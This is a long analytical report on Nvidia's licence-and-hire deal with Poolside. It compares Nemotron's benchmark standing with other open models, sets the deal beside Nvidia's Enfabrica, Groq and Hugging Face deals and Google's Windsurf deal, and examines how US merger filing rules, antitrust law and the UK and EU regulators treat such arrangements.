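OpenAI and Anthropic buy huge numbers of Nvidia chips, and a strong free model would compete with what they sell. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (21 August 2026) that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. They described a growing fear that open models would become good enough to wipe out the leading labs' profit margins at a fraction of the cost. Nvidia depends on those margins too, because they help the labs pay for their next computing clusters.

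Nvidia can reply that Chinese developers already put this pressure on the labs, and that one more open model changes little. This is true of Nemotron 3, which is too far behind to take much business from Anthropic, but it would no longer be true if Nvidia built the best open model in the world.

Another reply is that the work will still need chips on an open model. The number depends on why the open model is cheaper. Suppose a company cuts its AI bill by 56%, as AT&T reportedly did for coding. If the whole saving comes out of a lab's profit margin, the company may need as many chips as before. If it comes from using a smaller model that does less arithmetic, chip demand falls by the same proportion, and the company would have to use AI about 2.3 times as much to make up for it. Nvidia is betting that usage will grow at least that much. So far, demand for its chips has kept rising while prices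 per token have fallen, which supports the bet but does not show what a much better free model would do.

The big labs also have less reason to complain than it might seem, since several large AI developers are designing their own processors. A thousand medium-sized companies running Nemotron would give Nvidia a useful second market if its largest customers began to buy elsewhere. These smaller companies would also be less able than the largest customers to demand discounts.

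### Where Nemotron stands in December 2026

When Nemotron 3 Ultra came out in June, it scored 47.7 on Artificial Analysis's (2026) Intelligence Index, a combined measure of knowledge, reasoning and agent tasks. The highest-scoring American open-weight model from another company, Google's Gemma 4 31B, scored 39.2. Kimi K2.6 led the Chinese models with 53.9. Artificial Analysis worked with Nvidia to test Ultra before its release but ran the tests itself.

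Six months later the same model scores 12, according to Artificial Analysis' *Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B A55B*. The two scores are not directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis has since moved to harder tests. But Ultra's ranking has also changed, and it is now in the bottom quarter of large open-weight models, whose median score is 24.

The table combines the latest figures. The Progress Index is a separate scale that Artificial Analysis uses to compare models over time. The Intelligence Index scores from Lambert are approximate because he gave them from memory in conversation.

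| Model | Developer | Weights released | Intelligence Index | Progress Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | 4 November 2026 | Low 40s | 337 |
| Ergo | Amazon, US | 1 December 2026 | 38 | 323 |
| GLM 5.3 | Z.AI, China | By August 2026 | Low 30s | – |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines, US | November 2026 | Near GLM 5.3 | – |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia, US | June 2026 | 12 | – |

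*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the source of the Progress Index figures, measures an open model's lag from the first public closed model that reached the same score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open model, was 93 days behind, and Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind, a difference of about three months. The leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Raschka points out that labs may have had equally good private models earlier, so the real gap to the frontier is probably larger.

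The Agent Arena Index, a different ranking, puts the American models in a similar order. EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reported that Ergo is four points ahead of Inkling 2 Small on agent tasks and fourth among all the open models the index tracks. Inkling remains better at general chat.

Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with models from three founding members of Nvidia's coalition but left Nemotron out of its main charts. On DeepSWE, Amazon measured 77.9% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 74.2% for Ergo, 67.3% for Inkling 2 Small, 59.1% for Mistral Large 4 and 42.0% for Reflection's Beam. Amazon ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result, although it placed Kimi first. Laguna S 2.1 had scored 40.4% on DeepSWE in July.

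Ultra is weakest on the newest agent tests. Artificial Analysis measured its score at 53.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, close to the 56.4% in Poolside's July comparison, but only 0.5% on the much harder version 4.1. Ultra solved none of a set of scientific tasks in a terminal. GLM 5.3 scored 5.7% on those tasks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 35.7% in Amazon's own test.

Ultra is still fast, taking 4.7 minutes per task on the Intelligence Index against a median of 14.2 minutes for comparable models. It also writes 43% fewer tokens than the median model, which more than offsets its 25% higher price per output token. These advantages support Nvidia's case for using Ultra on routine calls, but they do not help a company that needs the model to plan a difficult job, which is what Nvidia built it for.

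The Chinese lead may not be permanent. Ergo finished ahead of every Chinese open model except Kimi in Amazon's DeepSWE comparison, even though it came from a company that had closed its advanced AI lab in July. That is encouraging for Nvidia, which has access to more chips than almost anyone. Customers who want an American open model also no longer have to wait for Nemotron.

### Nemotron 4 and the Poolside engineers

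On 1 December Nvidia announced that it would release Nemotron 4 Super in early 2027. The model is unrelated to Nemotron-4-340B, which dates from 2024. It has a new architecture that should generate tokens five times faster, with what Nvidia calls "frontier accuracy". Nvidia gave neither the model's size nor any test scores to support this. To match Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Intelligence Index, Super will need more than three times Ultra's present score, and Moonshot may have released a better model by the time Super arrives.

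Two other versions will follow, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达发布Nemotron 4 Super开源模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement. Lightning is for low-cost, routine tasks and Ultra is for the most complex ones. Neither has a release date. Trade press reports in August described a Nemotron in development with more than a trillion parameters, which would fit Ultra, but Nvidia has not confirmed the size.

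Nvidia has released smaller models in the meantime. By October, a version of Nemotron 3.5 Bolt was available with 74 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active. Unsloth has repackaged it for ordinary computers as *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF*. An 8-billion-parameter model for quick decisions, such as sorting support requests, is due in mid-December.

Bolt more likely continues Nvidia's earlier research than results from the Poolside deal, although it came out within two months of the deal and is about the size of model Poolside was good at. By August, Nvidia had already published a research model with 75 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active.

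There is no public sign yet that Nvidia is using the Model Factory. According to the summary of Nvidia's December announcement, the coalition contributed data and expertise to Nemotron 4, but the summary does not name Poolside. 凤凰网 lists Mistral, Perplexity, Databricks and CrowdStrike among the partners, along with two new security companies, ReversingLabs and Veracode. Poolside's absence from the summary is weak evidence that Nvidia is not using the Model Factory, since companies rarely advertise their internal tools and Poolside's former staff would now count as Nvidia's own.

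Nvidia also has not disclosed how many of the 109 accepted or what they are doing. If they started in the autumn, they probably came too late to choose the design of Nemotron 4 Super, because Nvidia and Mistral had been planning its base model since March. They could still have worked on its post-training, the stage that Poolside credited for most of the improvement in Laguna S 2.1. Nemotron 4 Ultra will be a better test of the deal, because it is the kind of model they were reportedly hired to improve and they should have had time to influence all of its development.

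## Comparable deals at Enfabrica, Groq, Windsurf and Hugging Face

Before Poolside, Nvidia had licensed technology from two chip startups, Enfabrica and Groq, and hired their leaders. TNW called Poolside the third Nvidia deal structured this way. Google made a similar deal with the coding startup Windsurf in July 2025, which led to a public dispute over employees who missed the payout. But two weeks after the Poolside news, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face outright for more than twice the Poolside licence fee.

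### Enfabrica

Enfabrica designed networking chips for AI clusters. A GPU in a large cluster spends part of its time waiting for data from other GPUs or from memory. Poolside's Titan shortens that wait in software, whereas Enfabrica worked on it in hardware, with a chip meant to replace several separate parts along the data's route. The company said its design could connect more than 100,000 GPUs.

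In September 2025 Nvidia paid more than $900 million in cash and stock to license Enfabrica's technology and hire its chief executive, Rochan Sankar, and other employees. Nvidia had been a shareholder in Enfabrica since 2023. No public account gives the number of people who moved or the division of the money between investors and staff. Buyers often give new employees stock in stages to encourage them to stay, so some of the $900 million may have been pay.

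Little is known about Enfabrica after the deal. TNW writes that the company continued to operate, but mentions no later product, customer or funding round. A company can take years to wind down, so Enfabrica's survival is weak evidence that startups do well after such a deal.

### Groq's chip and the people who left

Groq, founded in 2016, makes chips for inference, or running trained models. Nvidia dominates the market for training chips but faces much more competition in inference, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement* (2025).

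Groq's chip, the language processing unit (LPU), holds a model's parameters in very fast memory on the processor itself, which makes them quicker to fetch, as Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Groq deal* (2025) explains. A GPU stores them in separate memory chips beside the processor and has to fetch them repeatedly as the model generates text. Groq claims that its chip runs language models ten times faster, according to ARY News' *Nvidia signs licensing deal with AI rival Groq, hires founder Jonathan Ross*.

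The drawback is that each LPU has room for only a few hundred megabytes. Suppose it holds 250. A model with 33 billion parameters, about the size of Poolside's Laguna XS.2, takes up 33,000 megabytes at one byte per parameter, so it would need

33,000 ÷ 250 = 132 chips.

A single H200 could hold four copies of the same model. The LPU therefore suits companies that will pay for many chips to get fast answers, and Nvidia had no comparable product.

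On 24 December 2025 Groq announced that Nvidia had taken a non-exclusive licence to its inference technology. Jonathan Ross, Groq's founder and chief executive, moved to Nvidia along with Groq's president, and Simon Edwards replaced him as chief executive. Groq kept GroqCloud, the service through which customers use its chips.

It is less clear how many others left. US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026), who wrote to Nvidia about the deal's effect on competition, refer to "many of Groq's key employees". TNW mentions only the top engineers. Some press reports from December 2025 said about 90% of the workforce was moving, but neither company has published a number. If the 90% figure is right, the share of its staff that Groq lost is about the same as the share of its technical team that Poolside may lose.

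### What Nvidia paid for Groq

Nvidia's accounts put the price of the Groq deal at about $17 billion, although most reports say $20 billion. Its annual report gives the price as $13.0 billion at closing and another $4.0 billion within a year, including interest, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). The $20 billion figure came from CNBC, whose main source was Alex Davis, the chief executive of Disruptive, a Groq investor. Warren and Blumenthal repeated it in March 2026, after Nvidia had published its annual report.

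The amounts in later filings fit that total. Nvidia still owed $3.92 billion for the Groq licence on 25 January 2026. It paid $2.94 billion over the next six months and owed $986 million at the end of July. Subtracting the payments from the earlier balance leaves $977 million, and the other $9 million is presumably interest. The last payment should be due in late December 2026.

The missing $3 billion may be pay for the people Nvidia hired. Press reports in December 2025 said that Groq employees' unearned shares would become Nvidia stock, earned over the following years. Accountants treat such stock as wages for future work, so it would not count towards the price. Davis may also have given a round number, or one that included payments Nvidia never had to make. In any case, $17 billion is the better figure for the licence deal, and it is more than twice the $7 billion Nvidia spent on the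 networking company Mellanox in 2019, its previous record according to 3DTested's *Nvidia buys AI chip startup Groq's assets for $20 billion*.

The distinction also affects TNW's estimate that Nvidia committed roughly $27 billion across the three deals. With the figure from Nvidia's accounts, the total is

$0.9 billion + $17.0 billion + $6.0 billion = $23.9 billion,

or $24.9 billion with the investment in Poolside.

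Groq used the deal to return money to its investors, Sacra writes. Some of them had done very well in a very short time. Groq had raised $750 million in September 2025 at a post-money valuation of $6.9 billion. If it passed on the full $17 billion, before tax and equally for each share, every dollar from that round would bring back

$17.0 billion ÷ $6.9 billion ≈ $2.46

by the end of 2026, and the investors would still have their shares in what remained. The true amount depends on tax, preferences and how much cash Groq kept, none of which is public.

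### Groq after the deal

Groq raised $650 million after the deal, TNW reports, and in August 2026 it raised $350 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion, about half its earlier valuation. Disruptive led the August round. TNW writes that Nvidia took part, while Sacra says only that it planned to.

Groq also has to compete with Nvidia, the world's largest chip company, which now sells LPUs based on Groq's technology. In August 2026, eight months after the licence, Nvidia reported that its Groq 3 LPX accelerator was in full production. Designing a chip usually takes years, so Nvidia probably started from work that Groq had nearly finished.

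Poolside could have a similar problem, because a company that sells a non-exclusive licence can end up competing with a much larger company that uses its technology. If Nvidia uses the Model Factory to make better coding models and gives them away, banks and defence contractors will have less reason to pay Poolside for Laguna.

Poolside's valuation looks generous next to Groq's new one. Investors cut Groq's value by about half after its leaders left, while Poolside was still valued at the $12 billion it had sought when its whole team was in place. A similar cut would have valued Poolside at about $6 billion.

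This is only a rough check. Groq has its own chips and a cloud business, while Poolside has software, customers for its coding tools and perhaps an interest in the Texas site. Disruptive already owned part of Groq, so it wasn't an independent judge of the price either, but unlike Nvidia with Poolside, it wasn't also paying the company for a large licence at the same time.

### Windsurf and the employees left out

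Windsurf made a code editor with a built-in AI agent. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI's agreement to buy the company for a reported $3 billion fell through. Google then paid $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Windsurf's technology and hired its co-founders, Varun Mohan (the chief executive) and Douglas Chen, along with some of its researchers. Google took no shares. About 250 people stayed at Windsurf under an interim chief executive.

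That was on a Friday. The following Monday, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, announced that it was buying the rest of Windsurf, including its product, brand, customers and remaining staff.

The dispute arose from how the money reached people. In an ordinary acquisition, the buyer pays for shares, so employees who own some get money whether or not the buyer wants to keep them. In a licence-and-hire deal, the fee goes to the company, and its board decides how much to distribute and to whom. The buyer also negotiates pay directly with the people it is hiring, and it can put much of the total into those packages, which the other employees have no claim on.

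At Windsurf, about half of Google's $2.4 billion reportedly went to investors and half to pay packages for about 40 people who moved to Google, including a large share for the two founders. Employees who had joined Windsurf within the past year reportedly received nothing at first. Startup employees usually earn no shares until they have worked for 12 months, a rule called a vesting cliff. Accounts differ on what employees who had been there longer received.

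Critics, including the venture investor Vinod Khosla, accused the founders of leaving their team behind without sharing the proceeds. Many people accept lower pay at a startup because they expect a share if it succeeds. If a buyer can pay only the people it wants, that share is worth less, and other startups may find it harder to hire.

The founders' side answered that Windsurf still had more than $100 million in cash, a working product and paying customers, and that its employees still owned their shares. If the board had distributed all the cash, it would have had nothing left to run the company with. This is a fair point about the cash, but it doesn't explain why the packages for those leaving had to be so much larger than everyone else's. The shares were also hard to value on the day the company lost both founders and its leading researchers.

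Cognition settled much of the dispute by saying that all the remaining employees would share in the proceeds of its purchase, waiving their vesting cliffs and giving them their unvested shares early. Within a month, though, it had cut about 30 jobs and offered the other employees money to leave.

In November 2025, four months after its Windsurf deal, Google released Antigravity, a coding tool from a team that included Mohan and other former Windsurf staff.

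The same dispute is less likely at Poolside. The founders are staying with the employees who did not receive offers, and the company plans to distribute the fee to shareholders whether or not they move to Nvidia. The greater risk for Poolside's employees is that their options will expire before the payout. The board could waive the rules for them, as Cognition did at Windsurf.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

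On 3 September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy all of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, for $12,930,300,000. Hugging Face is named after an emoji, and the price is that emoji's number in the Unicode standard, 129303, multiplied by 100,000. The two sides had presumably settled on about $13 billion and then adjusted the price to match the emoji.

Hugging Face's founders had reportedly turned Nvidia down a year earlier because they wanted to keep the site independent. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji*, relays a Financial Times report that Nvidia had offered to invest $500 million at a $7 billion valuation, which would have given it a stake of about 7% and made it the largest minority shareholder. Clément Delangue, the chief executive, would not confirm the offer and said that reports about the company's fundraising can be far from reality. He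 said the planets had aligned in the summer of 2026. The price was also 85% higher than in the reported offer, which may have influenced the founders' decision.

The deal doesn't require anyone to leave Hugging Face, because its employees come with the company unless they resign. Shareholders sell their shares at the agreed price. Nvidia already owns some of those shares from a 2023 funding round that valued Hugging Face at $4.5 billion, so its net cost will be a little below the headline price. The developers who uploaded the models get nothing. Eric Hartford, who made an open model called Dolphin, told Forlini that he would be rich if he had received a dollar for each download.

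### What an outright purchase adds

Nvidia could not have got the same things from a licence. Much of Hugging Face's software is already free, including Transformers, a widely used library for running models. The company is valuable because so many people use its site. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* reports more than 18 million users, 3 million models and 200,000 companies. A licence to the code would have let Nvidia build a copy of the site, but it would not have brought those users.

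As the owner, Nvidia will also be able to set the site's prices, choose what appears first in a search and determine which chips are easiest to use. Hartford calls Transformers "the gatekeeper for model releases", because developers want their models to work with it on the first day. He expects Nvidia's ownership to create a bias towards its hardware even if nobody plans one. The site also holds information that competitors would want. Naveen Chhabra of the research firm Forrester told Axios that Nvidia would see which models and designs were gaining users weeks before the technology press did.

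Nvidia says it will keep Hugging Face open and will not require anyone to use its chips. Michael Monaghan, an investor quoted by Axios, thinks that neutrality is also good business because it keeps developers on the site. Nvidia's power is limited because people can copy open models to another site if Hugging Face starts to mistreat them. But Nvidia could keep its promise and still make its own chips the default choice, which might be enough to influence many users. Huang, who made the pledge, has since resigned, as Wheatley notes in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (2026), and Colette Kress is running the company as interim chief executive. She or a permanent successor will have to interpret the pledge.

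An owner can also refuse to deal with competitors, but Nvidia cannot stop Poolside from licensing the Model Factory to Amazon or Google. As Hugging Face's owner, Nvidia also takes on its debts, running costs and any lawsuits, whereas Poolside remains responsible for its own.

Buying a company also takes longer than a licence and hiring deal. Nvidia had closed the Groq deal and paid $13.0 billion by 25 January 2026, at most 32 days after the announcement. It expects to complete the Hugging Face purchase in the first half of 2027, between four and ten months after signing.

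The US Justice Department could extend that wait. Reuters reported in October that officials had asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use the site to hurt rivals, according to Stan's summary in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). Reuters cited two people familiar with the matter. CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but not the specific questions, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). The department declined to comment. It has also been investigating Nvidia's wider conduct for years, Hess writes in *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* (2026). An inquiry does not mean the government will try to block the deal, and there was no public sign of a lawsuit by early December.

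### Poolside beside the other four

| Deal | Price | What the buyer gets | Who moves | Who is paid | What becomes of the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Non-exclusive licence | Both founders and some researchers | Investors and the people hired; many others missed out at first | Cognition bought the rest |
| Nvidia and Enfabrica, September 2025 | Over $900 million in cash and stock | Licence | Chief executive and other staff | Division not public | Still operating, according to TNW |
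| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $17.0 billion in Nvidia's accounts, $20 billion in the press | Non-exclusive licence | Founder, president and many others | Investors and staff | Independent under a new chief executive; valued at $3.5 billion |
| Nvidia and Poolside, August 2026 | $6 billion for the licence, $1 billion for shares | Non-exclusive licence and new shares | Offers to 109 people, nearly all the model builders | Shareholders, by the end of 2027 | Independent under its founders; valued at $12 billion pre-money |
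| Nvidia and Hugging Face, September 2026 | $12.93 billion | The whole company | All staff, unless they resign | Shareholders, on completion | Nvidia will own it if the deal closes |

TNW is right that Nvidia used the same basic structure at Enfabrica, Groq and Poolside, licensing each company's technology and hiring important staff without buying the company. TNW also writes that Nvidia "takes a stake", but only Poolside's published terms combine a licence with new shares. Nvidia had already owned part of Enfabrica for two years, and it joined a Groq funding round, led by another investor, eight months after the Groq deal. The description "third deal of this shape" also rests mostly on Groq, because the evidence on Enfabrica is thin.

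Enfabrica, Groq and Windsurf all lost their chief executives. The largest difference at Poolside is that the founders are staying, while almost everyone who built the models has an offer to leave. Groq may have lost a similar share of its staff, but its founder left with them. One of the Poolside founders staying is Kant, who says he is among the few people who could rebuild the Model Factory.

Neither side has given its reasons, but Nvidia may have needed the founders less because it already has people to lead Nemotron. Groq's kind of chip design was new to Nvidia, so the inventor was worth more to it. The Poolside founders may also have preferred $1 billion and a company of their own to jobs in a very large one.

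Poolside's technology is also further from Nvidia's main business. Nvidia can sell a chip that uses Groq's designs, and better networking makes its clusters more attractive. Any return on Poolside's Model Factory will be less direct, so it will be harder to tell whether the deal paid off.

The Poolside deal otherwise looks quite ordinary for this group, in which buyers have paid for non-exclusive licences as though they were buying the companies. The Groq licence cost about 2.5 times the company's last valuation, and Poolside's costs twice the $3 billion valuation from its 2024 round. Google paid about 1.9 times Windsurf's last reported valuation of $1.25 billion. Nvidia's price for the whole of Hugging Face is 2.9 times its 2023 valuation. The comparison is rough, because Groq's valuation was three months old and Hugging Face's was three years old. Still, a buyer would not normally expect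 to pay twice a company's valuation just for permission to use its software.

Poolside's shareholders are due to receive $6 billion before tax and to keep a business that Nvidia values at $12 billion. The total, $18 billion, is 39% more than Nvidia is paying for Hugging Face and its 18 million users. Few buyers would have offered that much for the whole company, which is another reason to distrust the $12 billion figure.

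Nvidia has not settled on one type of deal. Stan reports that in October 2026 Nvidia was in talks to buy Reflection AI, an open-model developer it had already invested in, or to invest more in it. If Nvidia buys Reflection, it will get a working model developer, including its leaders, staff and the sole right to its technology. The Poolside deal does not fully give it any of these.

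## Whether the deal counts as an acquisition in merger law and accounting

Under the US filing rules, Nvidia almost certainly did not have to report the $6 billion licence or the job offers before going ahead. It probably did have to report its $1 billion share purchase, unless the shares carry no votes. US officials can challenge the deal whether or not Nvidia filed. In accounting, taking the licence and the staff together probably counts as buying a business.

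### The licence and the job offers

The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before a large merger and then wait, usually for 30 days, while officials decide whether to investigate. The act covers purchases of voting shares and of assets. The basic threshold in 2026 is $133.9 million, so Nvidia would have had to report the licence if it counted as an asset.

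The FTC office that runs the merger-filing system has long held that a non-exclusive licence is not an asset, whatever the price, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's article *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026). The owner can still use the technology, so on this view it has not sold anything. A licence that the contract calls exclusive counts as an asset only if it stops the owner from using the technology too. In a case from FTC (2009), a drug company was to receive "exclusive" rights to a product, but staff agreed that the licence was not an asset because the owner could still manufacture the product.

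The owner does not have to use the rights it keeps. FTC staff (2000) considered a university that had licensed out its technology and had generally not used it since, and answered that the university did not even need to intend to use it. In another case, FTC staff called a licence non-exclusive although the owner had promised not to license anyone else.

These answers help Nvidia because, under the filing rules, it is enough that Poolside has the right to use the Model Factory, even if it can do little with it once the people who built it have left.

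Hiring people does not count as buying assets either. The closest match to the Poolside deal comes from FTC (2002). A professional services firm was hiring several partners from a competitor, paying it to release them from non-compete agreements, and taking non-exclusive licences to its software. FTC staff agreed that the firms did not need to file, even though the payments might have exceeded $50 million, the filing threshold at the time.

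Such staff answers do not bind the FTC's commissioners, who can also change the position by making a rule. FTC (2013) made one for drug patents, under which a transfer of "all commercially significant rights" counts as buying an asset even if the owner keeps limited manufacturing rights. In the 2009 case, the transfer had not counted because the owner kept manufacturing rights. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 2015. But the rule concerns rights that only one company can use commercially, so extending it to a licence like Nvidia's would be a much bigger step.

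### The $1 billion stake

Nvidia's share purchase alone is well above the threshold, and Nvidia must also add the current value of the shares it already held. In most startups, holders of preferred shares can vote for directors, which makes those shares voting shares under the act.

The main exemption is for passive investors. A buyer does not have to file if it will hold no more than 10% of the votes and is buying "solely for the purpose of investment", meaning it does not intend to take part in the company's basic business decisions.

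Nvidia's new shares come to about 7.7% of Poolside, and the share issue dilutes its old ones by one thirteenth. If it owned a fraction x of the company before the deal, it now owns

1/13 + (12/13)x,

which exceeds 10% if x was more than 2.5%. At the 2024 valuation of $3 billion, 2.5% cost $75 million, or 15% of that year's $500 million round. Nvidia's contribution to the round is not public and later share issues may have diluted it, but an investor of Nvidia's size could easily have put in that much.

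Nvidia would have trouble claiming to be passive even below 10%. When the FTC wrote the rules in 1978, it listed conduct that could be inconsistent with a passive purpose, including nominating a director and being a competitor of the company. Nvidia develops the Nemotron models and Poolside develops the Laguna models, and Poolside had published a direct comparison of the two a month earlier. Nvidia could answer that Poolside may be leaving the business of building models. But Nvidia was buying the shares while negotiating a licence to Poolside's main technology and preparing offers to its engineers, and these matters seem to be among the most basic business decisions a company makes.

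Nvidia could have avoided a filing by taking non-voting shares, or securities that convert into voting shares later, since the duty to file normally arises only on conversion. The class of shares it bought is not public. HSR filings are confidential, so the lack of any announcement doesn't show whether Nvidia filed.

If Nvidia filed for the shares, it would normally have to attach the investment agreement, and officials could then ask about the licence and the hiring. Including $1 billion of voting shares, which Nvidia apparently did not do at Enfabrica or Groq, would have been an odd choice if its main aim had been to avoid scrutiny.

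### Structures designed to avoid a filing

Under Rule 801.90, officials can disregard any device that companies use "for the purpose of avoiding" a filing and apply the act to the substance of the deal. HSF Kramer describes how they applied the rule to Toshiba's 2016 sale of its medical equipment business to Canon. Toshiba needed the money before its financial year ended in March, which left no time for a review. Canon paid $6.1 billion for a single non-voting share and options over almost all the voting shares. A shell company bought the existing voting shares for a nominal sum and held them until Canon had clearance and exercised its options that December.

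The agencies argued that Canon had in effect owned the business since March, because Canon, not the shell company, stood to gain or lose from any change in the business's value. Canon and Toshiba settled in 2019 for $2.5 million each.

FTC staff later reduced the rule to a single test of whether the benefit that motivated the structure came from avoiding or delaying the filing. A structure that saves tax is acceptable even if it happens to remove the need to file. Toshiba's structure failed the test because Toshiba got its money early only by skipping the waiting period.

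Nvidia could have had several motives for licensing the Model Factory instead of buying Poolside. A licence left it with none of Poolside's debts and let the founders keep their company, and neither benefit is related to merger review. But Nvidia could also expect a licence to get the engineers working on Nemotron months sooner than an acquisition would, and that motive would count against Nvidia under the staff's test. Only internal documents could show which motive was decisive.

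HSF Kramer considers the staff's test too simple. It looks for features that the past cases shared, such as an agent holding shares for the real buyer, or ownership that changes hands again after clearance, and finds none in licence-and-hire deals. The precedents support this narrow reading, though the firm advises merging companies and so has reason to prefer it. No known term of the Poolside deal provides for Nvidia to acquire the rest of the company later. Unlike Toshiba's shell company, the other shareholders still stand to gain or lose the most from what happens to Poolside.

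Even after officials disregard the form of the deal, they still have to find a purchase that the act covers, and staff are not assets, however many move. Officials would probably have to argue that the licence is exclusive in practice. HSF Kramer accepts that this could happen, for example if the owner dissolved itself after granting the licence. Poolside has its founders and $1 billion of new money, so the example does not fit it now, but it would fit much better if Poolside gave the $6 billion to its investors and then closed.

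In 2025, the maximum penalty for failing to make a required filing was $53,088 for each day of violation, or about $19 million for a full year. Nvidia earns that much revenue in less than half an hour. A legal note on Mondaq still suggests that companies consider recording why they decided not to file for a deal of this kind.

### Challenging a deal that needed no filing

The filing rules determine only whether officials see a deal in advance. Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits buying shares or assets where the effect may be "substantially to lessen competition", whatever the size of the deal. Courts have interpreted "assets" broadly under Section 7, but how far the term covers a non-exclusive licence combined with a team of engineers is largely untested. The FTC Act prohibits "unfair methods of competition" whether or not anyone has acquired anything. The Sherman Act covers the abuse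 of monopoly power and agreements that restrain trade.

There is also no near-term deadline for challenging the deal. In 2020 the FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, although the agency had reviewed and allowed both at the time. The FTC lost in November 2025, partly because the market had changed so much.

A case against the Poolside deal would have to identify the competition that it harms. Laguna competes with Nemotron, but so do Kimi, DeepSeek, Qwen, Inkling and now Ergo, so losing Laguna would probably not raise prices for anyone. A better case would start from Nvidia's position in chips, since Warren and Blumenthal put its share of the market for high-end data centre GPUs at roughly 90%. A lab that wanted to move its training to another company's chips could have used a system like the Model Factory and a team that knew how to adapt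 it. The harm to such a lab is speculative, since Poolside had built its training software around Nvidia's chips and had given no public sign that it planned to switch.

Officials would also struggle to repair the damage if they won. A court could make Nvidia sell its shares or give up the licence, but it could not order 109 engineers to return to Poolside.

### What officials and lawmakers have done

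US officials have opened several inquiries into licence-and-hire deals. In a February letter to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) list an FTC investigation of Microsoft's deal with the chatbot developer Inflection, an informal FTC inquiry into Amazon's deal with the startup Adept, and a Justice Department investigation of Google's deal with Character.AI. None had led to a lawsuit by May 2026, according to *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2026), a submission from a technology trade group.

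US antitrust officials have sounded tougher on licence and hiring deals in 2026. In January the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency would look at them, and in March Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, called them a "red flag".

The inquiry closest to the Poolside deal concerns Nvidia's deal with Groq. On 9 September, the New York Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had structured the Groq deal to avoid review. The department opened its inquiry shortly after Groq made the deal public in December, and it has formally asked Nvidia to supply information, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). It could fine Nvidia but probably would not try to undo the deal. Citing the same report, 许 writes in *规避反垄断审查？*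 that the inquiry has reached no conclusion and may find that Nvidia did nothing wrong.

Nvidia responded that the Groq story shows "the American system working as designed". Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, points out that this defends the result but does not address whether Nvidia chose the structure to escape scrutiny. She also thinks the department will struggle to prove its case, because a non-exclusive licence does not transfer control of a company.

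The agencies may change the rules instead. In March 2026 they asked for comments on extending the HSR system to acquihires, "reverse acquihires" and some licences, according to Gibson Dunn's *FTC and DOJ Request Public Comment on Potential Modifications to Premerger Notification* (2026). They also asked which signs of influence over a company should rule out the exemption for passive investors. Changing that exemption would be easier, because the act already covers shares. Paul, Weiss (2026) thinks the agencies could narrow or abolish several long-standing exemptions.

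The antitrust agencies are starting from a weak position, however. A federal court struck down their previous overhaul of the filing form in February, and an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling, according to Davis Polk's *Antitrust agencies request public comment*.

The senators' February letter about Groq urged the agencies to block or reverse such deals where they break the law. In March, Warren and Blumenthal wrote to Nvidia to ask why it had licensed Groq's technology and hired its staff instead of buying the company, and what share of Groq's workforce it would take. Both letters predate the Poolside deal. 杨 writes that some lawmakers have criticised this type of arrangement, but does not name them or quote them on Poolside.

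### Microsoft and Inflection

In March 2024 Microsoft agreed to pay Inflection about $650 million, mainly for a non-exclusive licence to its models, and hired most of its staff, including two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Inflection continued under a new chief executive and shifted its focus from its consumer chatbot, Pi, to business customers.

In September 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, a merger occurs when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct, and an enterprise means all or part of a business's activities. The CMA could therefore find a merger without finding that Microsoft controlled Inflection as a company. Microsoft had taken on almost the whole team with its know-how, and the licence let that team keep working with the technology it had been developing.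 In the CMA's view, part of Inflection's business had moved to Microsoft.

The CMA then cleared Microsoft's deal with Inflection without an in-depth investigation. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had a very small share of UK chatbot use and had not built or kept a large audience. Inflection's models were not strong competitors either, so Microsoft would face about as much competition without Inflection.

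The European Commission similarly concluded that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a "concentration", the EU's term for a merger, because Microsoft had obtained everything necessary to take over Inflection's market position. But the deal was too small for the Commission to review on its own authority. Seven member states had asked the Commission to review it, but they withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled that countries cannot refer deals they have no power to review themselves.

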